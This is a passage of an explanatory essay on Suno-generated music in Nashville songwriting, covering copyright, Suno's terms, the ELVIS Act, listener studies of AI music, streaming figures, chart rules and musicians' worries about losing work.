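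The Copyright Office had considered mixed works like this two months earlier, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that writing a prompt doesn't normally make someone the author of the result, because a prompt gives too little control over the details. Trying again with a better prompt doesn't change this, and the Office compared it to rolling the dice again. But if people put their own creative work into the program and it is still recognisable in the output, they keep the copyright in that part. They can also claim copyright in creative changes they make afterwards.

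One of the Office's examples is a lot like a Suno Cover. An artist drew a picture by hand and used AI to turn it into a realistic image. The Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible, but not the realism the program added.

Assuming that Bridges uploaded a demo of his own song, the rights probably look like this:

| Part of the song | Who made it | Does copyright protect it? |
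|---|---|---|
| Melody and words | Bridges, or whoever wrote the song | Yes, as a composition |
| Singing and playing on the original demo | Bridges | Yes, as a sound recording |
| Chords and instrumental parts that weren't on the demo | Suno | Probably not |
| The new singer's performance and the sound of the band | Suno | Probably not |
| Edits made by hand afterwards | Bridges, if he made any | Yes, if they are creative enough |

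If a singer released the song without permission, Bridges could still object, because the recording would contain his melody and words. If somebody used four bars of the generated drums in a different song, he probably couldn't stop them. To register the song, he would have to tell the Copyright Office about any substantial AI material and leave it out of his claim.

This isn't much of a problem for a songwriter in Nashville, who is trying to sell the composition. A star who likes it will usually make a new recording with its own copyright. The problem is much bigger for someone who wants to release Suno's audio. The person who typed a sentence about a newsletter and a barking dog may have no copyright in the result. The law professor Sag (2025) points out in *Competition from AI music, Country Girls Make Do* that Spotify still seems willing to pay royalties on songs like that, so a track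 can earn money even if nobody owns it.

Ownership is harder to work out when Suno contributes small changes to a composition. The part-time songwriter from the pitch night took a minor chord and an octave jump from a Suno version of a finished song. No one can own a single chord, so this probably doesn't affect the copyright. If Suno had supplied the whole tune of the chorus, the songwriter's copyright wouldn't cover that tune, and a publisher would have reason to worry.

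### What Suno's terms give users

Under its September 2026 terms, Suno assigns to Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in their songs, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* (2026). Suno therefore gives them any copyright it holds in the songs, but it doesn't promise that one exists, and it can't create one by contract.

| | Free users | Pro and Premier subscribers |
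|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | No | Yes |
| Suno's own rights in the song | Not included in the assignment | Suno assigns them to the user |
| Promise that copyright exists | No | No |
| Downloads since September 2026 | Seven in total | 20 or 60 a month |
| Suno's permission to use what they upload | Permanent | Permanent |

Suno has been inconsistent about whether customers own the songs they generate. After the Warner deal, it changed its policy to tell paying users "you generally are not considered the owner of the songs", according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*. In September 2026, Brody said paying subscribers do own the music they generate. The assignment fits Brody's statement better, but neither statement determines what ownership a court would recognise. Under the terms, other rights holders may also collect money when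 users distribute songs elsewhere.

Suno's terms in May 2026, shortly before Bridges's interview, gave the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use, modify and distribute users' content (ConductAtlas, 2026). The licence is non-exclusive, so songwriters can still sell their songs to someone else, but they can't withdraw Suno's permission. The current terms also let Suno train its models on what people upload.

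Suno says it didn't train v6 on uploaded audio, but its terms would let it do so in future. Strohm, a music lawyer who refuses to use Suno himself, says in *Suno* that he got into trouble at a conference for calling songwriter demos a "reasonably legitimate use case". Publishers and songwriters told him they didn't know whether their unreleased songs would become training data. Some writers were horrified that publishers had made Suno demos from their rough recordings.

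Nashville songwriters often write in groups, which makes this worse. US law generally lets any co-owner of a song give a non-exclusive licence without asking the others. If three people write a song, one of them with a Suno subscription could probably license the whole song to Suno permanently.

### Demos that sound like a star

Copyright doesn't protect a voice, but a Tennessee law called the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) does. The law took effect on July 1, 2024, and covers any sound that people can readily identify as a particular person, whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation (Fowler, 2025). It protects the dead as well as the living.

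The simulation can come from a person as well as a computer. Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit* reports that Cash's estate has sued Coca-Cola under the law over an advertisement with a human singer who, the estate says, sounds just like Cash.

Fowler describes the law as making it illegal to replicate a creator's voice without consent, which would cover the demos that writers send to stars in imitations of the stars' voices. The law is somewhat narrower, mainly targeting advertising and making someone's voice available to the public without permission. A file that goes only to Jelly Roll's manager isn't obviously available to the public. Jelly Roll has the best right to complain, but he is also the person the writers hope to please, and he is unlikely to sue if he likes the song.

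The risk is greater if the writers send the same file to several other singers, post it online or let it leak. Then strangers could think Jelly Roll had recorded a song he may never have heard. It would be safer to ask Jelly Roll's manager first. Dustin Lynch's manager, who has confirmed that Lynch gets these demos, could presumably say yes to such a request.

The law also covers companies that offer software whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission. Suno has a decent defence, because its main purpose is to make songs and it asks users to prove that a voice is theirs before it will copy it. A program that sells ready-made copies of country stars' voices would have a much weaker defence. However, *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the Presley lawsuit accuses Suno of copying his voice and likeness as well as his records.

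## Does a song made this way hold as much value?

That depends on what Von meant by value. A Suno song holds up well for listeners, most of whom can't reliably tell it from a human one and often like it about as much. It usually does badly commercially, since fully AI-generated songs attract very little genuine listening. Some people get less out of a song when they know AI made it, though the loss is small in most experiments. Nearly all of this evidence concerns music generated entirely by AI. In Bridges's song, a person probably wrote the words and melody and AI produced the instruments and vocals, and researchers have hardly tested songs like that.

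### Can people hear the difference?

Kristin Robinson told Science Friday that 97% of listeners can't tell an AI song from a human one. The number comes from a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer, a French streaming service. Each person heard two AI songs and one human song, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer announcement.

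If passing meant identifying all three songs, people did worse than they would have by guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each song would pass 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of people passed. Something about those songs probably misled listeners, and other songs might have given a very different figure. Deezer also licenses software that detects AI music, which is worth more if people can't detect it by ear.

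Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). They paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from a 2019 collection, which predates Suno. After dropping people who failed an attention check or recognised a song, they had 308 listeners. Those who picked one song of a pair as the AI one were right 53% of the time when the pairing was random, no better than chance. They were right 66% of the time when the two songs sounded alike, and 75% when those songs also had lyrics.

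Similar songs are easier to tell apart, probably because a strange voice stands out when two pop songs are otherwise alike. A metal song and a pop song differ in so many ways that it's hard to know which differences matter.

These percentages overstate how well listeners did because they leave out the 43% of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. All of those answers were wrong or useless, and when they are counted, people correctly picked out the AI song only about a third of the time. Listeners did better if they had played an instrument for more than ten years, or if they paid attention to the voice and the technical quality of the recording. The man at the Nashville pitch night who said he had recognised Suno within ten seconds may have had a good ear.

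Musical training is less help in identifying AI music when there is no voice. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 71 music students 18 short melodies, all on the same virtual instrument. A program wrote some of the melodies, a composer wrote others, and the rest were the program's melodies revised by the composer. The students gave the wrong source for 54.7% of the human melodies, and their answers for the other two kinds were close to random. So people who recognize a Suno song as AI-made are probably relying more on the sound of the recording than on the tune.

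The Suno songs from Reddit dated from July 2023 to February 2025, and listeners would probably find v6 songs harder to spot.

### Which do they prefer?

A song can pass for human-made and still be dull, since many human-made songs are dull. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns against treating a test of whether people can identify AI music as a measure of its quality.

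In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) gave Suno and a human producer the same two written briefs, for a calming instrumental and an upbeat one, and played the four results to 152 people. Listeners preferred the AI piece 51% of the time and the human piece 43%. But they thought the human piece was better at creating the intended mood, by 59% to 34%.

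Two pieces of each kind aren't many, and both sides had a handicap or an advantage. The researchers used Suno's first attempt, while a real user might listen to a dozen. The human pieces came from Myndstream, the wellness music company where Ray Chaudhuri works. Still, the split between liking a piece and finding it effective fits some other results. He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, review 18 listener studies. In one, 101 people had trouble telling AI-generated Japanese pop from the human kind, yet found the human songs more emotionally intense. In another, 283 people listened to instrumentals meant to express ecstasy, rage, grief or terror. They recognised the emotion more often in human music than in Suno's, except for grief, where the two did about equally well. (Perhaps that is good news for country songwriters.)

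AI songs do better when researchers ask about realism. *Melody or Machine* (2025) describes a website where people heard two songs and chose the more realistic one. Songs from Suno's rivals Riffusion and Udio beat human songs. The site used Elo scores, a chess rating system that predicts how often one competitor will beat another from the gap between their scores. New Suno songs scored 1,014 and those from an existing collection scored 902, so people would choose the new song about 66% of the time.

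Figueiredo and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Grötschla and colleagues in which people generally preferred AI songs to songs by independent artists. But songs by independent artists on a free music site, or by a producer working to a brief, are a fairly modest standard, so these comparisons don't show that Suno can match the songs people already love.

### What changes when people know?

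Some researchers play the same music to everyone and change only what they say about where it came from, so any difference in the response has to come from what listeners were told.

The clearest of these experiments, *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026), studied whether people imagine a story as they listen. Wu and Holmes played eight piano pieces to 300 American adults. Four were by composers such as Beethoven and Ravel, and four were generated by a program called AIVA. Each piece was labelled "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" on the screen, regardless of its actual origin. People imagined a story 57% of the time under the human label and 50% of the time under the AI label, a drop of about an eighth. The actual composer made no detectable difference. The stories people imagined under the AI label were also slightly less engaging.

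Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found a larger effect. When they labelled the pieces correctly, 41% of listeners preferred the calm AI piece, compared with 72% when they swapped the labels so that it appeared to be human-made. For the upbeat AI piece, the figures were 37% and 50%. Swapping the labels improved the AI piece's reputation and damaged the human piece's, so the change is bigger than a single label would produce. Each group also had only about 50 people. Of the 34 listeners who preferred the calm AI piece when neither piece was labelled, 32 thought a person had composed it.

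In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used 76 instrumentals from Suno and a program called Stable Audio in a study of 178 listeners. They told one group that AI had composed all the music and another that the pieces were film soundtracks. The first group rated the music 2.88 out of 5 on average, and the second 3.18. After the researchers accounted for attitudes to AI, personality and musical taste, the gap fell to 0.21 points and could have been due to chance. People who were more positive about AI liked the music more, whatever they had been told about its origin.

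A third group in that experiment had to guess whether each piece was human or AI. Their average score was 2.87, almost the same as for people who thought everything was AI. So the word "soundtrack" may have raised the scores as much as "AI" lowered them. Suno's pieces also scored 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, a bigger difference than the label made.

All three of these experiments used instrumentals, but Bridges played Von a song with a singer. *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) tested songs with vocals on 400 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers described the creator as a human musician or an AI model that had done something good, bad or neutral. The AI description made no significant difference to any of their eight measures, including liking, beauty and feeling moved. Describing a human musician's bad behaviour lowered liking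 for the song by about 8 points out of 100. Describing the creator as an AI lowered liking by about 4 points, which could easily have been chance. Listeners seem to mind a musician bullying people more than they mind a song being made by AI.

The studies that He and Sun review are just as mixed. Several found that an AI label lowered people's opinion of the music, and some found no effect. In one study, 64 listeners rated AI-labelled pop songs higher for positive emotion. Genre probably explains part of the disagreement. Shank and colleagues found that an AI label reduced people's liking for classical excerpts but had little effect on their liking for electronic ones. Country is probably closer to classical, because its fans expect to hear people playing instruments and want the singer to mean it. An AI label could therefore hurt a country song more than these experiments suggest.

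It could also be larger outside the laboratory, where people don't have to listen to the music. One study in He and Sun's review found that resistance to AI songs weakened once people heard them, but someone choosing what to play at home can skip a song as soon as they see the label and never hear it. In Deezer's second survey, which Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music.

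### How much do AI songs earn?

Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures because it has been detecting AI music since early 2025. In October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on the busiest days. Those tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Wendel. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent.

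Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to how often people play each song. A fraudster uploads many songs, uses software to play them, and collects part of the pool. AI makes this easier by supplying enough songs to spread the plays across, so that no single song has a suspicious number.

If 85% of the streams were fake, the genuine ones would make up:

- At the low end: 15% × 1% = 0.15% of all streams
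- At the high end: 15% × 3% = 0.45% of all streams

That is between one stream in 670 and one in 220. The real share may be larger, since 85% was the highest figure Deezer found and came from the year before. It is still tiny for something that can make up half of a day's uploads.

The low share doesn't prove that people tried these songs and disliked them. Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so listeners have fewer chances to find them. New songs also compete with all older recordings, and most new songs by people get few plays too.

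Some listeners have AI songs in their playlists without realising it. Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. These figures come from different groups, so comparing them doesn't directly show the gap Wendel describes between what people believe and what they have. Having one AI track in a collection of hundreds is also weak evidence that someone has embraced AI music.

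None of these figures covers a Suno demo, which doesn't need to earn anything itself. "Say La V" earns its writers money through the recording Joe Nichols made with musicians. If a $500 demo and a Suno demo would both have persuaded him to record it, they were worth the same to the writers, before subtracting the $500 cost.

### "Walk My Walk"

In November 2025, "Walk My Walk," an AI-generated song by the AI act Breaking Rust, reached No. 1 on *Billboard*'s Country Digital Song Sales chart. This probably took few sales, because the chart counts paid downloads, which hardly anybody buys now. Saving Country Music's *AI Song Tops Billboard Chart* estimates that a song needs only 3,000 to 4,000 downloads to reach the top. At about a dollar each, someone could in principle buy the top spot for about $4,000.

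The site suspects that something like this helped Breaking Rust, but offers no proof. It also considers the song bad and barely country, though one reader replied that it was very good. Breaking Rust also appeared on *Billboard*'s Emerging Artists chart, so the act had some success beyond downloads.

The evidence of an audience is stronger for other AI acts. The Velvet Sundown, a band with AI-generated songs and pictures, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, according to Wu and Holmes. Earlier that year "A Million Colors", a fifties-style song by an AI act called Vinih Pray, got close to the top of TikTok's viral chart after people used it in their videos, including one of Kylie Jenner doing her makeup. Robinson noticed that the song sounded a bit strange before she found out it was made with AI.

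The closest parallel to Bridges's song is the music of Xania Monet, which climbed *Billboard*'s gospel charts. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, created Monet as a character to turn her poems into songs, with AI supplying the music. In September 2025 Hallwood Media, a music company that had previously worked with human artists, signed Jones to a deal reportedly worth millions of dollars. Jones receives the royalties. So a buyer can see a lot of value in songs with human words and AI music, or at least in being early to sign an act that makes them.

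### Labels, payments and charts

The rules mostly deal with fully AI-generated music and differ between organisations. Deezer has labelled such music since June 2025 and excludes it from recommendations. Before the end of 2026 it plans to add a switch that removes AI songs, albums and artists from a user's search results. It still pays royalties on genuine plays of AI songs, but not on plays it identifies as fraudulent. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that in July 2026 Deezer also began to remove AI tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for at least six months.

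*Billboard* was more lenient. By November 2025 it had identified the AI songs on its charts, but it let them compete with other songs. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, asked everyone who entered the 2026 awards whether they had used AI, and excluded fully AI-generated songs.

These rules could have strange results for songwriters who use Suno. Deezer's software looks for traces that AI programs leave in the audio, so it can't detect who wrote the words. If Bridges uploaded a demo and Suno generated all the singing and playing, Deezer would probably label the result the same way as a song somebody made by typing one sentence. But if he hired a band to copy Suno's arrangement exactly, the new recording wouldn't contain those traces.

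| | Song from a typed sentence | Person's song, Suno's recording | Suno demo, re-recorded by a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's AI label | Yes | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Deezer's recommendations | Excluded | Probably excluded | Included |
| Deezer's payment for genuine plays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Billboard* charts, November 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2026 Grammys | Excluded | Depends on what counts as "fully AI" | Allowed, but the entrant has to disclose AI |

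Many listeners want stricter rules. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 60% said fully AI-generated tracks shouldn't appear on major charts, and 80% wanted labels on both AI-assisted and fully generated music. A label for AI-assisted music would be hard to apply consistently. If every song that started as a Suno demo needed one, it might appear on a lot of new country records, and listeners would learn very little from it. "Say La V" wouldn't need a label if the rule covered only AI-generated parts that listeners can hear on the recording.

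### Effort, experience and communication

People who think a Suno song is worth less often start by objecting to how little effort it took. Saving Country Music asks why a track that Suno generated in seconds should compete with one that half a dozen people spent hours or days on. When a reader asked whether it would be better if the program took an hour, Saving Country Music rightly conceded that time wasn't the main problem. People don't think less of a good song because the writer finished it quickly, and a $10,000 session can produce a terrible record. Bridges's advice to "get out of the way" of a song would make no sense if its value came from hard work.

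A better argument is that a song's value depends on the experience behind it. The composer Laurie Spiegel told Science Friday that art depends on "something honest and authentic coming from inside of you", and that AI programs have no emotions to express. A song about divorce seems to mean more from somebody who has been through one. But country stars regularly sing about things that happened to other people or never happened, and the session guitarist may not be thinking about the song's subject at all. Nobody expects everyone on a record to have lived through what the song describes. The objection is much stronger if nobody involved has lived through it or tried to imagine it, as with a song that AI wrote and performed.

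The most convincing argument is that many people hear a song as something another person wanted to tell them. Wu and Holmes found that listeners heard less intention to express something when the music was labeled as AI. Those who heard less intention also imagined fewer stories. This exploratory result doesn't prove that one caused the other, but it is what we would expect if the argument were right.

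Label experiments can't show whether listeners are mistaken to rate a song lower when it is labeled as AI-made. If the value of music lies in the sound, marking down a piece because of its label is prejudice, since every note is the same. If a song is partly a message, the label matters, just as it would matter to learn that a love letter had gone to everyone on the street. Both views predict lower ratings under an AI label.

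People want different things from music. One participant in Stammer and colleagues' experiment wrote, "If it sounds good then I don't mind if it was artificially generated." Others said that AI music had no soul. Some thought it would suit studying or relaxing, when few people are listening for a message. Spiegel has doubts about AI, but she also said that what matters is the music itself and what it does for us.

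### A person's song with a machine's band

The arguments about experience and communication are weaker against the kind of song Bridges described. If he wrote the words and the melody, listeners are right to hear somebody trying to say something. Suno changed how the message sounds, as a hired band would have.

But performers communicate something too. If only the words and melody counted, every recording of "You Belong to Me" would be worth the same, and Bridges would have had no particular reason to play Dylan's. People love a recording because of how the singer delays a word or nearly loses control of a note. In a Suno song with a generated singer, a model produces those details, although it may pick up some from the demo. The song still conveys what the writer had to say, but without most of what a singer and a band would have added.

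The public seems to make a similar distinction. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 54% said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one. Bridges's method falls between the two, because he would have supplied the song but AI would have invented the band and singer, which goes well beyond mixing.

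Fleckenstein and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of mixture. People wrote and sang the songs in their study, and software then changed the singers' voices. The label credited AI with everything, but listeners still didn't penalise the songs significantly, so an accurate label might have done even less harm. The researchers translated the lyrics into Norwegian so that nobody would understand them. That suited their purposes, but it meant listeners couldn't judge the lyrics, which are the part of a country song that is most clearly the writer's.

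Other studies of music made by people and AI together are only loosely relevant. In a study that He and Sun describe, 57 listeners found such tracks particularly hard to identify and were cautiously open to them. In Chang and Jing's study, the program composed the mixed melodies and a person corrected them, which is the reverse of Bridges's division of labour. The students' ratings differed by about 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale depending on who they thought had composed a melody, but they may have decided that a person wrote a melody because they liked it.

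An accurate label, such as "written by a person, played and sung by AI", would probably lead to ratings between those for the two usual labels. People who listen mainly to the words might hardly mind the AI performance, while people who love great singers could mind it a lot. Von had more than a label to go on, because the man who made the song had just explained the method to him in person.

The song may also have mattered to Bridges whether or not anyone else heard it. A Saving Country Music reader who makes what they call "half-AI" songs wrote that it meant a lot to hear songs from many years ago finished as they had imagined them.

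## Why do musicians who use it also find it frightening?

Musicians who use Suno have heard how well it does work that earns them or their friends a living, so they are understandably both impressed and worried. Bridges didn't explain what frightened him, at least in the exchange that Kaloi quotes. Other musicians have said they fear that a demo tool will replace co-writers and players, that people will stop learning to sing and play, and that listeners will stop believing human songs are human. The first fear has already come true for some people who played on demos. The other two are harder to prove, and Suno's publicity has made all three fears worse.

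### Bridges and his digital double

Filmmakers made a digital copy of Bridges long before Suno existed. In *Tron: Legacy* (2010) he played both Kevin Flynn and Clu, a program that looks like Flynn did in the late 1980s. CinemaBlend's *Ahead Of Tron* explains that the filmmakers made Bridges look decades younger for Clu. He discussed this on a podcast in September 2024, and The News International's *Jeff Bridges, 74, didn’t like his ‘Tron’* (2024) reported the conversation that month. The host, Josh Horowitz, suggested that nobody's face and body had been through more scanners, and asked whether that scared him a little. Bridges said he "wasn't particularly fond of that recreation of myself" and thought it looked more like the comedian Bill Maher.

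Cracked's *Jeff Bridges Hated How ‘Tron’* jokingly calls this complaint the definitive argument against AI, but the complaint is about quality, which better software would resolve. Bridges seemed to accept the rest. Cracked paraphrases him as expecting that producers who book him from now on will be leasing his image.

Leasing is a decent arrangement for somebody with a famous face. A producer who wants Jeff Bridges can't substitute another actor, so Bridges can ask for a good price. But a songwriter who wants pedal steel on a demo rarely needs a specific player, and Suno's steel part doesn't sound like anyone in particular, so there is nobody obvious to lease it from. Bridges can find AI frightening in general and still enjoy using Suno as a free band, while a demo singer who hears the same song has more reason to worry about next month's bookings.

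### Do the same people use it and fear it?

Many musicians who use AI probably also find it frightening, but the best figures on use and worry come from different surveys. Moises and Water & Music found that 67% of respondents used some form of AI, while PRS for Music found that 79% worried about competition from AI-generated music. Taylor, in *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised over claims most people*, mentions an older study in which 82% of artists were concerned that generative AI could put them out of work.

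If the percentages for use and worry applied to the same group of musicians, some people would have to be in both camps. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two shares minus 100%:

- Any AI, with the Moises figure for use: 67% + 79% − 100% = 46%
- Any AI, with Tracklib's lower figure: 32% + 79% − 100% = 11%
- Song generators, with the Moises figure: 16% + 79% − 100% = −5%, so there might be no overlap at all

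The last line is the relevant one for Suno. In principle, everyone who generates songs could be among the 21% who aren't worried. The calculation also combines songwriters in a British royalty society with people who mostly use or follow one app, so even the first two results are rough. Still, those two results make it hard to believe that the musicians who use AI and the musicians who worry about it are separate groups.

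The evidence about Suno itself comes from individuals. Saving Country Music reports that Joe Nichols, who tests his own songs on the program, told Taste of Country that its singers are "the best singers in the world combined as one singer" and that nobody can do anything as good. Because he has used Suno, Nichols can't assume it's probably rubbish, as someone who has never opened it can.

He and others may keep using it because refusing puts them at a disadvantage and protects nobody. At the Nashville pitch night, the publisher's representative took perhaps six songs out of fifty. If one writer brings a song with a full band from Suno and the rest have rough recordings, that writer may stand out. Once all fifty songs have a Suno band, the publisher still takes six, and the band no longer makes anyone stand out. A writer who then goes back to a voice and a guitar may only hurt their own chances.

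Songwriters who used to pay for demos now save that money, but some of them also lose bookings on other people's demos. It isn't hypocritical for those writers to use Suno and hate what it does to the town.

### Is Suno just another Auto-Tune?

Auto-Tune is software that corrects a singer's pitch. When Evan Paul of Taste of Country asked Nichols how using it differed from having Suno sing, Nichols said he didn't "view it much differently", because Auto-Tune saves time too. Saving Country Music disagreed. Auto-Tune needs a performance to correct, while Suno can create a vocal for a whole song in seconds.

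The site is right about the tools, but it also presents the history of Auto-Tune as a warning. Auto-Tune was first used to fix one or two flat notes in a great take, and then performers who can't sing came to rely on it. Songwriters who now use Suno for demos could later use it to replace co-writers, then musicians, and eventually everyone.

Money is the obvious reason the use of Suno could spread from demos to finished records. The saving that tempts a songwriter to skip the demo band could also tempt a record label to skip the band on the finished record. People who made their living from demos lose work as soon as songwriters stop hiring demo bands.

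A label that released Suno's audio would probably own less of the record, and a publisher would have the same problem with words or melodies from Suno. Many large buyers also refuse generative AI in a final recording. These obstacles probably make a co-writer who brings good lyrics fairly safe for now. A co-writer who mainly builds the track during the session has much more to fear, because Suno does that well and the other writers don't have to give it a share of the song.

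Players can also keep getting hired but have fewer creative decisions to make. When Kenny Chesney wanted a sound from a Suno demo copied, Kenny Greenberg still had work, but he might otherwise have chosen the sound himself. A guitarist who spends the day imitating such demos gets the same pay for less interesting work.

Nichols objects to pretending. He can't stand singers who use Auto-Tune on stage, because a live show is "the one time that you can be honest and authentic". That explains how he can experiment with Suno at home and also call AI inauthentic. But the demo band still loses the booking, even if everybody is honest about why.

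### The drum machine comparison

A Saving Country Music reader predicted that within a couple of years nobody would ask whether a song was AI. The reader argued that people now rarely complain about Auto-Tune or drum machines, and never about MIDI. The site's author replied that many country fans still mind drum machines. He had expected AI to take over almost completely by the second quarter of 2026, and he credited public hostility with stopping it.

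The comparison is quite good for demos. Another reader pointed out that nobody expects a finished single's notes to disclose that the demo had MIDI tracks, or to credit the people who played on the demo. Drum machines had also changed demos well before Suno. The one-person studio demos that Michael McFarland described had no drummer, though the songwriter still had to pay somebody.

It works less well once we look at how much of the music each device supplies.

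| | What the musician supplies | What the technology supplies | Whose work it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Tune | A sung performance | Corrected pitch | Some of the singer's retakes |
| Drum machine | A rhythm, or the choice of a preset one | Drum sounds and steady timing | The drummer's |
| Synthesizer | The notes | The sound | That of players whose instruments it imitates |
| Suno, with an uploaded demo | The words, the melody and perhaps the chords | The arrangement, the band and usually the singer | The band's, the singer's and much of the producer's |

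Someone using a drum machine still has to decide what the bass player does and then find one, while a Suno user can leave both to the program. Synthesizers and drum machines also gave skilled people new work programming them. Suno may create some similar work, since someone has to choose between versions and edit the result, but a songwriter can do that alone by typing ordinary sentences.

Suno also differs from a drum machine in the source of its sounds. A drum machine can produce them with a circuit, while Suno was trained on recordings by the kind of musicians it now competes with. (A sampler, which plays back pieces of recordings, is more like Suno in this respect.) A drummer could dislike the drum machine without feeling that it was built from recordings of drummers who never agreed to their use.

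The site's author said that nothing compares with turning a two-sentence prompt into a finished song in seconds, which fairly describes how the song about the newsletter and the barking dog was made. The method Bridges described is closer to using the older machines, because a person still has to write the song first.

### Will people still learn to play?

Nichols thinks Auto-Tune has produced "a generation of singers that sing like Auto-Tune", with a nasal, pinched tone. Saving Country Music warns that AI could shape human writing and singing in the same way, even among people who never use it. This is plausible, because musicians learn by copying what they hear. But the claim about Auto-Tune is one singer's impression, and picking up a style by imitating Auto-Tune isn't the same as losing a skill.

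The more direct danger is that people skip the practice, which was A.B. Eastwood's objection to running a half-finished song through Suno. Stereogum's *Mary J. Blige Did A Fucking Suno Commercial* (2026) recounts a similar objection from the producer Jermaine Dupri to an app that supposedly copies the mix of any song on Spotify. Mixing is balancing and shaping the separate parts of a recording. Dupri called the app "wack" and doubted it would work. He considers Dr. Dre the greatest hip-hop producer because Dre used the same drum breaks as everyone else and made them sound new in the mix. A beginner who copies Dre's mix doesn't learn how Dre made it.

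Dre doesn't share the worry. He recently said that he had used AI to enhance his music, and that the only people who see it as a threat "are the people who have trouble creating", according to STAR 94.1's *Suno Pulls Controversial Ad With Mary J. Blige Amid Backlash* (2026). This is a poor reply to session musicians, because even a superb guitarist can lose a demo booking if the songwriter only needs something good enough to play for a publisher. It answers the fear about skill better, at least for someone like Dre, who learned to produce records before these programs existed. A 16-year-old with Suno on their phone is in a different position, and it will take years to find out what happens to them.

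### "It's not really enjoyable"

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, gave musicians good reason to suspect that the company doesn't value practice much. On a technology podcast, 20VC's *Mikey Shulman, CEO @Suno* (2025), published on January 10, he said "It's not really enjoyable to make music now" because it takes a lot of time and practice. He thought most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. 404 Media's *CEO of AI Music Company Says People Don’t Like Making Music* includes what he said just before that. He said that Suno wanted to change how a billion people experience music by giving everybody the joy of creating it, not just make existing musicians 10% faster.

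The host, Harry Stebbings, brought up running, which is often unpleasant until people get fitter and come to love it. Shulman answered that most people stop before that point, according to The Daily Dot's *CEO of AI music platform claims ‘it’s not enjoyable to make music’*.

In context, he was arguing for making music accessible to more people. He has a point about beginners, since plenty of people own a guitar they gave up on after a month. The headline that people "don't like making music" is also broader than what he said. But he offered no evidence about how most people feel, and he described an activity many musicians love as a problem for his company to fix. One musician went back to a song after a two-week break just to spite him. Another person, who had played around with AI music and also made their own on a computer, found the AI music silly but hated companies marketing it as superior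 to traditional methods.

Shulman responded on January 13. According to Taylor, he wrote that watching the interview had made him "cringe" and that he had expressed his thoughts badly, which was his fault and not the interviewer's. He said he hadn't meant to discourage anyone from learning music or improving their craft. But he didn't say whether he still thought most people dislike most of the process.

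The remark is a poor fit for the people Bridges was talking about. Maggie Reaves writes about 200 songs a year, so she presumably enjoys it. Suno gives her faster and cheaper demos, which is close to the modest improvement that Shulman said wasn't enough to build a company on.

### When people stop believing a song is human

Luke Bryan has had to deny that AI wrote one of his songs, and Nichols may have the same trouble with "Say La V", even though he recorded his own version. One Saving Country Music reader thought the record "sounds AI", and another compared it to a Suno prompt for a danceable Jimmy Buffett song. They had just read an article about the demo, so they may have heard what they expected.

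If most songs are sung by humans, even a listener with a good ear will wrongly accuse many people of using AI vocals. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 new country songs have AI vocals, and that a listener spots 80% of those but also wrongly suspects 10% of the human ones. The listener would identify 40 AI songs correctly and wrongly suspect 95 human ones. These numbers are invented, and they assume listeners are more accurate than the experiments found.

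- AI songs the listener catches: 80% × 50 = 40
- Human songs the listener wrongly suspects: 10% × 950 = 95

Of the 135 accusations, 95 (about 70%) would be wrong. Sounding more human wouldn't help a singer much, because the listener's mistakes are spread over a much larger number of human songs.

Humanable's certificates for human-made songs give musicians something to show in reply. The affidavit behind each one can't prove how someone wrote a song, but lying in an affidavit is more serious than lying in an interview, so it should deter some people. The affidavit also covers the words and melody, which Deezer's detection software can't check.

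Certification is weakest when a song has co-writers, because a songwriter can't always vouch for them. "Say La V" would be hard to certify for a different reason. People wrote and recorded it, but Nichols heard Suno's arrangement in between. Under a strict rule, that demo would disqualify the song. It would qualify under a looser rule, even though one fan has already sworn never to play it.

Certificates can also hurt people who don't have them. If fans come to expect one, a songwriter who has never used AI will look suspicious until they sign up. That would help Humanable's business, but it isn't a reason to doubt the company's sincerity.

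### The Mary J. Blige advertisement

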